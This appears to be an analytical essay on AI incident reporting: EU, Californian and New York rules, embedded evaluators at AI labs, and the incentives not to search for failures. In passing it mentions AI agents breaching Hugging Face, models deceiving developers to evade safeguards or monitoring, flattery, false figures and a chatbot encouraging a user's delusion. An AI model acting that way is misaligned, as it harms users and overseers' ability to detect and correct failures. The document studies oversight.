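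Reports also depend on someone recognising a malfunction. If a device that reads scans misses a small tumour, the doctor may blame a difficult scan, and the patient may not learn of the tumour for a year. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined the database's reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the current system cannot properly assess their safety. An analyst would need to know how many scans each version of the software read and how often later tests contradicted its readings. A hospital could supply much of this by comparing the software's readings of a random sample of scans with the patients' later diagnoses.

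Another American reporting requirement yields little data on AI failures because it was designed to protect investors. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and are liable for misstatements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with 1,901 AI incidents. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either beforehand or in its next filing. Filings covered the types of risk behind 67 percent of system failures, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to elections or public information. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

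A company can list "errors by our AI" as a risk in its filings for ten years without giving a date or number. Specific disclosures may work better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. This is encouraging, although operators who must publish injuries also have a reason to record fewer of them.

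### The law in December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most to developers of advanced AI in Europe and the United States. In the table, "serious incidents" means events such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
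| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Serious incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Not the reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not the reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
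| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities | Not the reports |

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive events. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the article's aims. Wei and Heim found these two purposes hard to combine.

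The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to start in August 2026, but it probably has almost no practical effect yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed the obligations for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the delay may not formally apply to it. But section 1 contains the rules that define a high-risk system, and until those apply, it is unclear who would have to report.

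The delay will also affect the data once reports begin. Orrick notes that the high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their providers substantially modify them. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. An unchanged hiring tool from 2026 may therefore never appear in the reports. If older tools fail more often, the reports will make hiring software look safer than it is. Analysts will make this error worse if they divide reported incidents by the use of all hiring tools, because that total includes tools whose failures nobody has to report.

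The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) should reduce one kind of fragmentation, because a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will normally report incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the relevant national authority. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data after release but does not specify a method. The template would be a good place to ask providers for exposure and search effort.

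The separate duty for general-purpose models, in Article 55, already applies. It covers models that the Act regards as posing a systemic risk, mainly because of the computing power used to train them. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for these models promise a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The report should include the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events, an analysis of the cause and any related near misses. The code does not require companies to report how often people used the model or how hard the company searched for incidents, so the reports would be more useful for explaining individual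 incidents than for estimating rates.

Companies also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, report that OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' breach of Hugging Face. They think the breach was reportable but that later incidents may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. A count of formal reports would include the Hugging Face breach but omit RubyGems.

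The AI Office can request more information than companies volunteer. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office sent both companies requests for information in October 2026 because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. The amended Act requires the Office to publish certain enforcement decisions, but not incident reports. Outsiders may therefore see mainly the cases in which a company broke the rules, while incidents at companies that complied remain confidential.

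California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. It covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and theft of a model only if someone is hurt as a result. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That wording probably explains why officials decided that the Hugging Face breach did not require a report. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* contrasts this deadline with Europe's. Faster reports shorten the delay that analysts have to correct for, but they don't capture failures below the threshold.

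### Putting analysts next to the records

Confidential records can still be useful if independent analysts can see them. In a note that the Air Ministry later reprinted, Blackett explained that in 1941 the records of actual operations were too secret to send to weapons laboratories, so anyone who wanted to analyse them had to work in or near the operations rooms. Operational research sections therefore sat inside the commands. Officers supplied data and explained the circumstances, and scientists analysed the data and gave advice but not orders.

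Blackett later described a case in which this access mattered. British aircraft attacked submarines with depth charges set to explode about 100 feet down, because the average submarine saw the aircraft early enough to dive to roughly that depth. E. J. Williams, a physicist who worked with Blackett, realised that aircrews no longer knew where to aim once a submarine had dived that deep. The submarines they could hit were still at or near the surface, where a charge exploding at 100 feet did little damage. Williams recommended a setting of 25 feet, and attacks became much more successful. A summary of all sightings would have hidden the mistake because it would not have separated the submarines that aircrews could aim at from the rest.

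Working inside an organisation did not guarantee that anyone would act on the findings. According to Dyson, a colleague at Bomber Command discovered that far fewer men escaped from downed Lancasters than from other downed bombers, and blamed the narrow escape hatch. Dyson recalled that getting a larger hatch approved took about two years. The analysts could not publish their figures in wartime, so they could only keep trying to persuade their superiors.

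In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators a similar position, with some freedom to publish. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff from the nonprofit METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
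| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In principle, METR's position at Anthropic is better than OpenAI's arrangement for finding unexpected failures, because an employee can follow a clue from one team's records to another's. OpenAI brings in four organisations with different methods, so one may notice what another misses. But an agreed scope also limits which failures evaluators report. If it covers attempts to evade monitoring but not false statements to users, readers cannot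 tell from the evaluators' reports which is more common.

Redactions and delays can also distort the public record, even if each one is reasonable. If a company redacts details of security failures more often than details of other failures, readers will know least about security. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing the number of redactions, the reason for each and the date they finished the report. They should also state which records they requested but did not receive. Since METR works at both companies, it could apply the same definition and search method to each, if OpenAI's scope allows it. This would allow a much better comparison than the companies' own disclosures do.

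### Objections and incentives

The simplest objection is cost. If a reviewer needs three minutes per conversation, a random audit of 5,000 conversations takes 250 hours. A large developer can easily afford that every month, but a small business that uses someone else's model may not be able to. The model's provider could run one audit across many customers, with their permission, and give each its own results. Most of the six fields take very little work to record, because software can fill in the dates, the version and the number of uses.

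Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping logs than to keeping the fields. A monthly count of runs contains nothing about any user, while a full conversation may include a medical history. To estimate failure rates later, a developer can keep a random sample of conversations, record each conversation's chance of selection and delete the rest on schedule. The sample will often miss rare failures, so the developer should also keep conversations that a monitor flags. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers retain sensitive material and give it to investigators on request, rather than include it in incident reports.

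Legal liability may discourage good records more than anything else. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data with it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he explains why few companies do. Someone suing for damages has to establish a harm, and a company's internal account of what an AI system did and why could provide the evidence. Courts can order the company to hand over that account. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting. McGregor argues that this legal risk gives the people who best understand the failures a strong reason not to write them down.

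He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements. For example, the lawyers might read about a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusion, then tell the engineers to make it question such beliefs. This could fix individual faults without producing a file that blames the company. But the requirement would omit the dates, number of cases and exposure, so the engineers could not tell whether the fault was common or whether the fix worked. The lawyers should pass on that information too, since it describes how the company found a failure, not who was at fault.

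Avoiding records also carries legal risks, because complaints and bug reports exist anyway and a court may ask why a company that received hundreds of them never investigated. McGregor also thinks that AI products are generally becoming safer and that incident data are the best way to prove it. Lawmakers could help by protecting a report from use in court while keeping the underlying facts available to any victim who sues. The European Commission has taken a small step in this direction by stating, according to act legal, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

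McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments already know how to collect data on software vulnerabilities and companies object less. That seems politically realistic, but the data would omit flattery, false figures and most other failures that involve no attacker. He asks governments to label such collections clearly as security data, which would at least warn analysts not to use them to rank all kinds of failure. He expects a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, to make wider federal reporting possible, though he also expects a difficult argument over its terms and thresholds.

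The incentive not to look for failures is the hardest to change. The European, Californian and New York reporting deadlines all start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that searches less has less to report. Suppose one company searches a million runs and finds 50 failures, a second searches 10,000 and finds 2, and a third does not search. The first found 5 failures per 100,000 runs searched and the second found 20, although 2 failures are too few for a precise rate, and nothing is known about the third. Judged only by the number of failures found, the third would look safest and the first most dangerous.

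If companies published how much they searched alongside how many failures they found, they would gain much less from not looking. Regulators could also require a minimum random audit, and waive penalties for failures that a company finds and reports promptly, as the FAA does for pilots. Companies might still search where they expect to find little. Evaluators inside the company could check for this by planting known failures and counting how many reach the final report. If only 10 of 50 planted failures reach it, a low count of real failures is weak evidence that few exist.
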